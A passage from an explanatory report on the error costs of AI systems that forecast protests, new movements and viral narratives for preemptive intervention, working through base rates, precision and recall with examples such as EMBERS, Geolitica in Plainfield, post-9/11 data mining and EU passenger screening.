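# Error costs of AI systems that act early on predicted social movements and viral narratives

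## What do these systems predict, and what happens when they raise an alarm?

Governments, police forces and online platforms use artificial intelligence to search posts, news reports and records of past unrest for protests, new groups and fast-spreading stories that may lead to violence or other harm. The operator, meaning whoever runs the system and decides how to respond to its output, may then act before any harm occurs. Police may start watching a group, a platform may show its posts to fewer people, or a commander may send police vans to a town square. Acting against a group, gathering or story because of harm that is only predicted is called preemptive intervention. It can prevent a riot, but it can also target people who were never going to hurt anyone. Because the intervention changes what happens next, the operator often cannot find out afterwards whether it prevented harm or was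 unnecessary.

The systems look for nascent movements and viral narratives. A nascent movement is a group of people who have begun to act together around a shared cause or slogan but do not yet have a settled organisation. A viral narrative is a claim or story that passes from person to person quickly enough to reach a large public. The two often occur together. In the summer of 2024, for example, false stories about who had killed three girls in the English town of Southport spread online before riots in England and Northern Ireland.

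### Who runs them

Forecasting programmes cover whole countries or provinces and usually leave others to act on the forecasts. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, describes its programme in *CAST methodology*. Every week it forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province over the next six four-week periods. The model uses protests and riots as inputs but does not predict them. PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, runs a system with Uppsala University that forecasts armed conflict up to three years ahead. Research on protest tends to be more local. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) uses Bolivian news headlines to forecast whether protesters will block the country's main roads on each of the next seven days.

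Police and intelligence units read social media directly. Britain's National Internet Intelligence Investigations team is assigned to flag early signs of potential civil unrest, according to The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts*. By August 2026 it had sent 106 posts to local forces, including 50 in June. These figures come from *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026), a hostile account by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group. They do not show how much of the searching is automated.

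Platforms have their own teams that look for hoaxes and for networks of accounts or groups that seem to be heading towards harm. Facebook's staff faced this problem with the "Stop the Steal" groups after the 2020 US election. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom has introduced measures requiring social media services to prepare crisis protocols and limit harmful content during disorder, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2026).

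Some government units sit between the police and the platforms. A minister told Parliament that the job of Britain's National Security Online Information Team is to analyse online "narratives and trends" that bear on national security and public safety (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Online Information Team*, 2025).

### One group, from slogan to action

In an invented case, somebody opens a social network group on a Monday to campaign against a town's waste incinerator, under the slogan "Close it or we will". By Friday the group has 30,000 members, people in three other towns have copied the slogan, and a few members have posted photographs of the incinerator's fence.

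Someone must first choose the target event, the outcome that the system is meant to predict. It might be a riot within 14 days, any unauthorised protest, or "serious harm". This choice determines what counts as an error. If 5,000 people hold an unauthorised march to the incinerator and go home without rioting, an alarm was false under the first definition and correct under the second. ACLED distinguishes protests from riots by the participants' conduct. In a protest they do not engage in violence, though others may use violence against them, while in a riot demonstrators or mobs throw stones, destroy property and the like. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti chose to predict disruption caused by social conflict on any of six national routes, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Designers have a practical reason to prefer frequent events that some office already counts. According to PreventionWeb's *AI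 for social risk forecasting and explanation*, models of this sort are most useful where data exist on change in frequently occurring phenomena. This preference can lead designers to choose a target other than the rare, serious outcome that justified building the system.

Next the designers need past cases with known outcomes, to train the model and test it. No archive lists the groups that would have caused a riot if left alone, so they use a proxy label, a recorded stand-in for the target event. In Bolivia the label comes from the state road agency's log of closures. This is about as reliable as such labels get, because a road is either open or shut. A platform might use a moderator's verdict that a group broke the rules, but that verdict is an employee's opinion of the group and may have little to do with what its members later did. Labels that software extracts from news reports also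 contain errors. Roff (2020), in *Uncomfortable Ground Truths*, cites a test of GDELT, a large automated database of world events, in which only 35.3% of the entries for protest, its most accurate category, were correct.

The input signals are whatever the system can observe before the event. For the incinerator group, they might include how fast it grows, how many members also belonged to groups that the platform has removed, whether a handful of accounts send most of the invitations, and whether posts name a date and a place. Dates and places are often easy to find because organisers usually announce protests well in advance to attract a large turnout. Shukla and Sanghvi (2025) used this observation to build a system for news articles, described in *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction*. Mood is a weaker signal. Roff points out that the designers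 of EMBERS, an unrest-forecasting system that began in Latin America, scored mood with a translated list of English words that psychology students in Florida had rated. Any such list would rate "Close it or we will" as angry, but it would rate most campaign messages the same way.

A model combines the signals into a score. Suppose the group gets 0.12. If the system is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies, about 12 of every 100 groups with that score would go on to riot. Many scores can't be read as probabilities and only rank cases from more to less worrying.

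The operator has also set a threshold, the score above which it acts. Here it is 0.10, so the group's score raises an alarm. The threshold reflects how bad the operator considers a missed riot compared with a needless intervention, even if nobody has written that comparison down, and the data don't determine it.

In most organisations, a person then reviews the alarm. The College of Policing's *Diary of an internet intelligence investigation researcher* describes this step at a British police force. Shortly before lunch, a supervisor tells the researcher about a possible non-violent protest that evening. The researcher quickly scans social media for discussion of it and writes an assessment of the group's previous activity. Such assessments help planners decide where to send officers. A reviewer can dismiss an absurd alarm in seconds. It is less clear that review catches plausible false alarms,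 because the reviewer often has only a few hours and mostly reads the same posts that the software has already scored. Routine reporting may also push reviewers towards finding something. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that contractors who monitor social media for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) must deliver reports every day, even when they have no activity to report.

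Last comes the action, and the options differ a great deal in severity.

| Action | Who takes it | What changes for the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal alert | Any operator | Nothing yet, though a record now exists |
| Closer watching | Police, platforms | Analysts read more of its posts, usually without its knowledge |
| Referral | Government or national police units | A platform or a local force decides what to do |
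| Warning or visit | Police | A member learns that officers are reading |
| Label | Platforms | Readers see a notice beside the post |
| Demotion | Platforms | Fewer people see its posts, which stay up |
| Limits on invitations | Platforms | Recruitment slows |
| Removal | Platforms | Members lose their meeting place and often each other's contacts |
| Deployment, or a ban on gathering | Police, governments | Members meet officers on the street, or break the law by turning up |

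Operators often combine these actions, and one organisation's action can serve as another's alarm. During the 2024 riots, the National Security Online Information Team referred content to platforms, which assessed it themselves and decided what to do, according to an earlier ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The visibility and timing of an action matter to the group as well as its severity. Members will notice a removal at once and can complain about it, but they may never learn of a demotion. An apology a fortnight later does little for the incinerator campaign if the council has already voted.

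The people who build the model may not know any of this. An expert quoted by Roff says, "We do our models but then throw them over the wall," and adds that the modellers do not know when their work changes policy.

### Why a crowd differs from a suspect or a street corner

Better-known predictive tools in policing score a person or a place, so an analyst can identify what the prediction was about. The incinerator group has no fixed boundary, and most of its 30,000 members clicked a button once. The copies in three other towns might be part of the same case or three new ones, and the choice changes every statistic about the system because it changes the number of cases. If forty members smash a gate while the rest stay at home, analysts will disagree about whether the group rioted or only those forty people did.

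The group's membership also changes while the operator decides what to do. A score from Wednesday is based on people who may have left by Saturday, and the person who brings petrol to the march may never have joined the group.

Most of what such a group does is lawful, such as complaining, signing petitions, sharing news and planning a march, so monitoring picks up a lot of ordinary politics. In Philadelphia this has included posts against AI data centres, as Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. In *Stop the Chill* (2026), which advocates a ban on scoring the mood of whole populations, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that such tools flag "viewpoints, not actions". Its examples come from both left and right, and include a US Postal Service programme that in 2021 tracked right-leaning accounts discussing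 protests against lockdowns. The objection applies to a system that sorts posts by whether they are positive, neutral or negative towards a government agency, which Maxwell reports is part of the ICE contractors' work. It is weaker against a system that looks for posts with a date, an address and a request for petrol, because such posts contain much more than a viewpoint.

People may also disagree afterwards about whether there was any harm. Honest judgements of Bolivian roadblocks, for example, can differ widely. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti cite estimates that a month of continuous blockades costs 4% of national output, and reports that food prices tripled and patients died because nobody could move them. They also describe blockades as a long-standing means of negotiation, note warnings about criminalising protest, and say that nobody should use their system to do so. Even plain facts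 can stay in dispute. Maxwell writes that in June 2026 two ICE agents gave a New York content creator, Paigelynn Gonyea, a written warning over a post that identified an agent who had killed a woman in Minneapolis. The government later alleged that Gonyea had published the agent's home address. Gonyea denies it and has filed a request for the evidence. There is far more to dispute when 30,000 authors are involved than in this case, which concerns one post by a named author.

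### Counting right and wrong alarms

For all these difficulties, once somebody has fixed the cases and the target event, every case falls into one of four boxes. The Bolivian forecasts give real proportions. At a threshold of 0.39, one day ahead, the model caught 78% of roadblocks, and 51% of its alarms were right. Protesters had blocked a road on roughly 38 to 41% of days. Taking 40%, a thousand days work out like this:

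| | Roadblock | No roadblock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 312 true positives | 300 false positives |
| No alarm | 88 false negatives | 300 true negatives |

The usual measures are all ratios of these boxes.

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the target event would occur: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 312 of 612, or 51%.
- Recall is the share of target events that the system flags: 312 of 400, or 78%.
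- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags: 300 of 600, or 50%.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what a police commander who has just received an alarm wants to know. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, which is closer to the concern of a peaceful campaigner.

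Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more roadblocks. At 0.60, the Bolivian model's precision rises to 66% and its recall drops to 20%. Over the same thousand days, that means about 41 false alarms and 320 missed roadblocks, compared with 300 and 88 at the 0.39 threshold. A haulage firm choosing when to reroute heavy cargo might prefer the higher threshold, and a hospital that needs oxygen the lower one. Raising an alarm every day would give a precision of 40% and a recall of 100%, so at the lower threshold the model adds eleven points of precision but misses about a fifth of the roadblocks. Even this slightly overstates the model's performance, because Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti chose the 0.39 threshold using the same days on which they measured the result.

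Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, can be very misleading. PreventionWeb reports accuracies of up to 76% for forecasts of violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. If violence occurred in 24% of cases, a system that never raised an alarm would also be 76% accurate.

The table omits lead time, the time between the alarm and the event. Lead time matters because an alarm an hour before a march leaves time for little except sending police vans. But forecasts usually get worse as lead time increases. The Bolivian model scores a randomly chosen roadblock day higher than a randomly chosen quiet day about 68% of the time when it forecasts one day ahead, and 58% of the time at seven days, compared with 50% for random guessing.

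Predictions people make without software can be sorted into the same four outcomes. In the months before the riots of 2024, British police chiefs advised that far-right activism was not a public order priority and that disruption from protests would probably be "minimal", according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police risk assessment before riots said far-right threat probably ‘minimal’*. This looks like a false negative, but only loosely, because the advice ranked broad causes and did not score any particular gathering.

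### Predicting an event and preventing it

Detecting, forecasting and intervening rest on separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Detection describes what is already there, such as the incinerator group having grown to 30,000 members and its posts naming a date. Anyone with access can check that today. A forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a riot within 14 days, and testing such forecasts means waiting to see what happens across many groups. Intervention rests on the claim that acting will lead to a better outcome than leaving the group alone. Waiting cannot test that claim, because once the operator has acted, nobody can see what the group would have done otherwise.

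An accurate forecast does not necessarily support the action taken in response. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) used machine learning to predict the next day's protest activity during the 2024 uprising, and its better model accounted for about 65% of the variation in data held back for testing. The strongest predictor was violent force by the authorities or other organised groups to disperse or contain protests, ahead of the protests' own momentum and the number of deaths. An official with that model could have foreseen a large protest, sent in armed police to stop it, and faced a larger one the next day. The ranking gives no support to the assumption that a reliable alarm makes a crackdown work. But it does not prove that the force caused the protests, since governments also use force where protest is already growing, and this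 part of the analysis was not designed to test causes.

The no-action probability is the chance that harm would follow if nobody intervened. The intervention effect is the fraction of the expected harm that the action prevents, and it can be zero, or negative if the action provokes people. Suppose that 100 groups each have a 12% no-action probability of rioting, and that the operator acts against all of them with an intervention effect of one half. On average, six groups riot instead of twelve. Of the 94 that stay quiet, six would have rioted without the action and 88 would have stayed quiet anyway, but the operator cannot tell which are which from how they behave afterwards.

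## How many alarms are false when the event is rare?

A 12% chance of a riot would be very high for a new group. Nearly all new groups are harmless, so a system that screens them all is looking for a handful of dangerous groups among tens of thousands. Most of its alarms will be false even if it is very good at telling dangerous groups from harmless ones.

### The calculation

Suppose a platform screens 100,000 new groups a month, and 20 of them would lead to serious violence if nobody intervened. Its system has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 78% and 50% for the Bolivian roadblock model. It flags 18 of the 20 dangerous groups and about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless ones.

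| | Would turn violent | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| No alarm | 2 | 98,980 | 98,982 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

Only 18 of the 1,018 alarms are right, so precision is about 1.8%. False alarms outnumber correct ones because non-events are so much more common than real events that 1% of them is still more than 90% of the real events.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates:

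precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all groups that are both dangerous and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. The result is 0.00018 ÷ (0.00018 + 0.009998), or 0.0177, which is the share of flagged groups that are dangerous.

Before any alarm, the odds that a given group is dangerous are 1 to 4,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by 90, the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 56.

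For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the multiplier would have to be 4,999. With recall still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.018%, or one harmless group in roughly 5,550. The platform could lower the rate by raising its threshold, but it would then miss more of the dangerous groups. If the scores of dangerous and harmless groups follow two bell curves of equal width, the threshold that gives even odds flags only about 9 of the 20 dangerous groups, along with 9 harmless ones. Catching all 20 dangerous groups without changing the false-positive rate would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.5%.

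### Why a good test score can hide the problem

The platform's system classifies 98,998 of the 100,000 groups correctly, so its accuracy is about 99%. A system that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 99.98%. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) point out in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that even an algorithm with 99.9% accuracy would misjudge 10,000 people in a population of 10 million.

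Researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead. They plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area beneath the line. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous group scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The Bolivian model's 68% was an AUC. On the bell-curve assumption, the platform's system would have an AUC of about 0.995, where 1 is perfect. But AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares one dangerous group with one harmless group. If 40% of groups were dangerous, as with Bolivian roadblock days, the system's AUC would be the same, but 98% of its alarms would be right. AUC also counts performance at thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless groups.

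Test data can mislead in a similar way. Algorithms learn poorly when almost every case is harmless, so developers often train them on subsets with more equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Verhelst and colleagues warn that accuracy on such data may not carry over to a whole population. Suppose the platform's developers test their system on 1,000 groups that turned violent and 1,000 that did not. It flags 900 of the violent groups and 10 of the others, so about 99% of its alarms are correct. On the platform itself, there are 5,000 harmless groups for every dangerous one. At the same error rates, only about 2% of the system's alarms would be correct there.

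All of this assumes that somebody knows the base rate. In practice nobody knows that 20 groups in 100,000 would turn violent. It might be 5 or 100, and precision changes accordingly:

| Dangerous groups per 100,000 | Alarms | Right alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,004 | 4 or 5 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1,018 | 18 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% |

The operator receives a thousand or so alarms in every case. Working out the base rate from the exact number would require an extremely precise estimate of the false-positive rate, because an error of 0.02 percentage points changes the count by 20 alarms, more than the difference between the first two rows. Testing the system on 10,000 groups known to be harmless would only narrow the false-positive rate to between about 0.8% and 1.2%. A vendor who quotes a precision for such a product is therefore either assuming a base rate or using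 the one in the test data.

### Predictions that nobody acted on

Precision is hard to measure in the field once operators act on their alarms. The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, unintentionally avoided this problem by buying prediction software that, according to its officials, it never used to direct patrols.

The software was Geolitica, formerly PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen. Because it scores places, its results are not direct evidence about movements, but the test is a rare case in which nobody acted on the alarms. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that the software made 23,760 predictions between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Each one named a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet square. The journalists removed the 129 predictions whose boxes an officer had happened to visit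 during the shift, which left 23,631. They then looked for reported crimes of the predicted type during the predicted shift, widening each box to 600 feet square to allow for imprecise addresses.

Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) matched a reported crime. About 0.1% of burglary predictions did. In total, fewer than 100 predictions were right, according to the accompanying news story, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

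These figures count only reported crimes. The Markup cites a federal finding that only 41% of victims of violent crime went to the police. If unreported robberies and assaults matched predictions at the same rate as reported ones, precision would rise from 0.6% to only about 1.4%.

The low precision is partly a result of how many predictions the software made. It issued 80 a day, while Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, or slightly more than one a day. Even if the software had predicted every crime once, only 1.4% of its predictions would have been right. So precision alone can't distinguish a bad model from one set to raise far too many alarms. Recall is more informative here, and it was also poor, since the software anticipated only 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. A department that sent a car to all 80 boxes every day would still have missed nine out of ten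 crimes, so recall matters even for software meant to send officers to the right place in advance, though The Markup considers it less useful for judging such software.

Officers passed through 44 of the boxes where the software had predicted robbery or assault, and nobody reported a matching crime in any of them. This is weak evidence that the officers' presence deterred crime. At a precision of 0.6%, one would expect about a quarter of one crime among 44 predictions, so there would probably have been none even without the visits.

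### The argument over terrorism

The base-rate objection became prominent after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American agencies considered searching commercial and government records for people who might be planning terrorism. Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this could not work. They compared the search to testing 300 million people for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A test that catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would find 297,000 patients, but nearly three million healthy people would also be sent for a biopsy, and more each time the screening was repeated.

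Terrorists are far rarer than that. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that Western countries produce about three new global jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a system that screened 100 million people would flag about a million harmless people and find two or three terrorists, or roughly 370,000 false alarms for each terrorist found. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviews the literature and reaches the ratio in the title. That ratio is a projection, not a count from a working system, but it isn't especially pessimistic. At Sageman's base rate and 90% recall, a system would need a false-positive rate of about 0.27% to match it.

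Jonas and Harper also argue that terrorist attacks give an algorithm no pattern to learn. Major attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently. Credit card companies, by contrast, can build their models from many thousands of known frauds a year.

Jonas and Harper's main example is a list made just after the September 11 attacks by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Asher searched American records for Muslims with what he considered suspicious ties or living arrangements, and picked out 1,200 people as the biggest threats. Five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%, even though the hijackers and their methods were already known. This report would instead say that the list had a precision of 0.4%. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people who ended up on the list, was only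 about 0.0004%. Much of the disagreement over such systems arises because one side is using precision and the other the false-positive rate.

In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Taipale (2007) answered Jonas and Harper. Taipale argues that although attacks are rare, the steps leading up to them happen often enough to train models on. An agency could, on this view, model identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases separately and combine the results. This is a reasonable answer for terrorism, because several of those steps are crimes that investigators can check and prosecute whether or not an attack would have followed. It works less well for a nascent movement, because the steps before a riot are mostly recruiting members, agreeing on a slogan and naming a date, which peaceful campaigns also do.

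### When a cheap second look is enough

Taipale accepts the arithmetic. By his own figures, a classifier with 99.9% accuracy looking for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people would produce about 100 false alarms for every correct one. He objects that critics imagine a single pass over a single database, after which everyone on the list suffers, whereas a sensible agency would use the alarm only to decide who deserves a closer look.

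For that purpose, the useful measure is lift, which is how many times more common the target is among the flagged cases than in the whole population. The platform's system has a lift of about 88. Its 1,018 flagged groups include 18 dangerous ones, while 1,018 groups chosen at random would probably include none. At 20 minutes a group, reading the flagged groups takes about 340 hours a month, which two or three people could do. Asher's list had a lift of more than 60,000, though much of that was due to hindsight.

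The critics agree that low precision is sometimes acceptable. Jonas and Harper note that well over 90% of targeted advertising letters go to people who won't buy anything, but each mistake costs only about a dollar and takes a moment of the recipient's time. Schneier makes the same point about card fraud in *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (2007), since a false alarm there means one phone call to the cardholder. The disagreement is about whether the harm from investigating a suspected terrorist or movement is closer to that of a phone call or a biopsy.

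Suppose the platform adds a review that keeps 90% of the right alarms and only 5% of the false ones. About 16 dangerous groups and 50 harmless ones remain, so precision rises from 1.8% to about 24%. That is a large improvement for a few hundred hours of work, but three of every four groups the platform then acts against are still harmless. The review also discards one or two dangerous groups, so the platform misses about four of the 20 instead of two. Taipale suggests finding missed cases by following links outwards from confirmed ones. He cites early research on model systems in which this left almost no misses, but acknowledges that real systems need more study. Such links are more informative in a small conspiracy than in a group of 30,000 people who each joined by clicking a button.

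The 24% also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes from the model. The model sends them the thousand harmless groups that look most dangerous, such as those that post angry slogans and photographs of fences. Reviewers who might wrongly flag only 5% of harmless groups chosen at random may wrongly flag 30% of these if they find the same things alarming as the model does. Then 300 harmless groups remain alongside the 16 dangerous ones, and precision is about 5%. Adding a third reviewer who reads the same posts won't help much.

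According to Sageman, the people whom terrorism indicators wrongly flag are mostly open sympathisers who never turn to violence. A reviewer reading their posts would probably flag them too.

Europe's screening of air passengers shows that a second check can remove false alarms on a large scale. National police units compare airline booking records with databases of wanted people and with preset risk criteria, and staff then check each match by hand. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, told the European Commission that in 2019 the automated stage flagged 0.59% of passengers and staff passed 0.11% on to the authorities. Applied to a year's air traffic, that is about 5.5 million people flagged and a million passed on. Using the same Commission figures, the EU's Court of Justice said in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that human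 review had found at least five in six automated matches to be wrong. In Germany, staff reduced 111,588 matches in 2019 to 1,960, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021).

Staff can reject so many matches because most of them are cases of mistaken identity. Booking records often lack a date of birth, and many travellers have names similar to those of wanted people. A reviewer who finds the birth date elsewhere, which the software did not have, can settle the question immediately. No such fact exists for the incinerator group, so the reviewer has to rely mostly on the posts that produced the alarm to judge whether its members will riot next week. Even the passenger figures show only how often staff agreed with the software, not how many of the million people passed on had done anything wrong.

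European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, criticised the Court for relying on human review without requiring any minimum precision from the automated stage. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) argues that the judges overlooked confirmation bias, the tendency of people to find what they have been told to look for. It also reports that the judges ruled out self-learning systems for this screening because a reviewer has to be able to understand why the program produced a match. That requirement partly addresses the problem of shared errors, because a reviewer who knows that the program flagged a post for the word "petrol" can check whether the post was about fuel prices.

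The second look must also place little burden on the person flagged, and it must come before any action is taken. American schools that monitor pupils' writing show what happens otherwise. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that software from the company Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. That precision of about a third is far better than the 1.8% of the platform's unreviewed alarms, and few people would object if each alert only took up a minute of a teacher's time.

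In one photography class, the software deleted pupils' pictures before the principal called the pupils in about suspected nudity. Those with copies on their own devices showed that the alarm was false. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old's offensive joke to friends in an online chat. The police arrested the girl the same morning, and according to her family she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little time to review the message first. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the product as intended, and that its purpose is to let adults step in before a problem reaches the police.

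Taipale would probably object to that arrest too. The Senate testimony defends low-precision alarms on two conditions: an alarm may start an investigation but must not automatically bring serious consequences, and agencies should use the method only against threats, such as terrorism, that most people agree the state should pre-empt. A platform that automatically demotes every group above its threshold fails the first condition, and a police unit that screens for unauthorised but peaceful marches would have trouble meeting the second.

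## How well can protests and new movements be forecast?

The fullest public record of a real protest-forecasting system comes from EMBERS, which began forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid for it, and a team led from Virginia Tech built it. The software emailed its warnings to IARPA unedited, and an outside team scored them against what happened. EMBERS tried to predict any civil unrest that newspapers reported, including peaceful marches and strikes, so the scores measure how well it predicted protests in general and are very little evidence of how well it predicted riots.

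### How EMBERS produced a warning

*'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues) describes a system that used tweets, news sites, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates, databases of political events, and counts of people using Tor, a tool that hides a user's location. It issued about 40 warnings a day. Each gave a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest, why they would protest, whether they would be violent, and a probability.

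Five separate models produced the warnings:

- The planned-protest model looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- The volume model was a regression on daily counts of protest-related words, together with exchange rates, Tor use and recent political events.
- Dynamic query expansion started from a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets containing them, added the words that stood out in those tweets, and repeated the search until the list settled. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
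- The cascade model measured how tweets on a topic passed from users to their followers, and used the size and duration of these chains to forecast protests the next day.
- The baseline model used no news at all. If a combination of place, weekday, group and reason had occurred at least twice in the past three months, the model predicted it again.

A final stage merged the results and discarded exact duplicates. It treated two otherwise identical warnings up to two days apart as one protest with a revised date. If a model had left out a detail, the software filled in the most common value from past protests. It could also move an improbable warning to a nearby city where such protests happened more often. Finally, it estimated how well each warning would score and withheld those with the lowest estimates. Data on past protests therefore shaped even the warnings that began with new tweets.

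### What counted as a correct forecast

Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspaper reports. The EMBERS developers did not help compile it, which makes the results more credible than most in this field. A warning could match a listed protest if both were in the same country, the predicted and actual dates were within seven days of each other, and the warning came before the newspaper report. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other. Software then paired warnings with protests to maximise the total quality score, which gave up to one point each for the date, the place, the group and the type of event.

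*EMBERS at 4 years*, a retrospective by Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, who developed the system, includes an example of how generous the scoring could be. EMBERS predicted that people in education would protest about pay in the Brazilian city of Curitiba on 10 March 2013. The warning was matched to a protest about housing on 8 March in Matinhos, about 85 km away, and scored 3.09 out of 4. It might have been useful to an analyst tracking unrest in Brazilian schools and universities, but a police commander who relied on it would have sent officers to the wrong place two days late.

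That score was typical. In one month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report in detail, the average quality score was 3.11, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 82%. Performance varied a lot by country: in Brazil EMBERS caught every listed protest but only 45% of its warnings were right, while in Paraguay every warning was right but it missed a third of the protests. The retrospective gives results for three years alongside IARPA's targets:

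| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Quality score (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |

The lead time is the time between the warning and the newspaper report of the protest, so a warning sent after a crowd had gathered could still count if no newspaper had covered the protest yet.

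These figures are far better than the precision of 1.8% in the platform example, mainly because protests in Latin America are common. MITRE listed hundreds every month, so the date predicted for a large country would usually fall within a week of some protest. To check how much this contributed to the score, Ramakrishnan and colleagues built a simple comparison model that issued warnings at the rate of events in the previous three months. EMBERS did better, averaging about 3.2 for quality between September and December 2013, against about 2.5 for the comparison model. It also made nearly twice as many perfect forecasts in 2013. But repeating the recent rate of protests was enough to get more than three-quarters of the EMBERS quality score.

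### Forecasting by reading the announcement

In *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016) searched for advance announcements by organisers of 288 of the protests that EMBERS was meant to predict. They found advance notice of 225 (78%), while 49 were spontaneous and 14 were unclear. The finding that more than 75% of protests are public knowledge beforehand comes from this sample and applies to countries where protest is legal.

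The planned-protest model used this directly. Its difficulties were mostly in interpreting language, such as working out which Friday a tweet referred to or which of several towns in an article would host the march. It got the dates right slightly over 80% of the time. In March 2014, the model on its own had a recall of 51%, a precision of 73% and an average lead time of four days.

A program that found every announcement and predicted nothing else would have a recall of about 78%, almost the same as EMBERS achieved in its third year. The match is partly a coincidence, since the planned-protest model missed many announcements and the other four models made up some of the difference. But much of the system's skill evidently came from reading plans organisers had already published. This is useful to a haulage firm or an embassy that can't follow every union's website, but less useful for preemptive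 intervention, because the easiest groups to detect are those most open about their plans.

The developers also removed each source in turn to test how much it contributed. Without social media, recall fell by 33%, but precision rose by 79% and lead time by 30%. Tweets therefore helped EMBERS catch protests that the news had missed, but also caused many false alarms. Without news and blogs, lead time fell by more than half, which suggests that the early warnings came mostly from those sources.

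### What EMBERS missed

Some failures had simple technical causes that better software can fix. In March 2015, when about a million Brazilians protested against President Dilma Rousseff, EMBERS badly underestimated the number of protests. Its developers had recently installed new software for interpreting dates, and their Portuguese translation of its Spanish rules did not work well enough. For 1 December 2014, the system predicted protests across Mexico but failed to identify the cities, partly because people were writing the date as "#1Dmx".

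EMBERS missed the start of the Brazilian protests of June 2013, though it tracked their growth and peak. The protests began after a small rise in bus fares, and millions of people eventually joined demonstrations about corruption, public spending and police brutality. In the retrospective, Muthiah and colleagues distinguish such spontaneous protests, which have a known cause but no known date, from planned ones. They say a forecaster must know about the underlying anger and also recognize which of many similar events will trigger a protest. They think the beginnings of some upheavals, such as the rise of Islamic State, may be impossible to forecast.

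EMBERS did beat the simple comparison model on surprising events, defined as protests far more numerous than the previous three months would suggest. But four of the 13 events listed are the second month of a wave already on the list, such as Brazil in July 2013. The comparison model was also bound to do badly, because it predicted that the next month would look like the last three. The test shows that EMBERS could recognise a surge from current news and tweets, which is valuable, but it doesn't show whether EMBERS could spot a movement before the surge.

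### Why a new movement can surprise everyone

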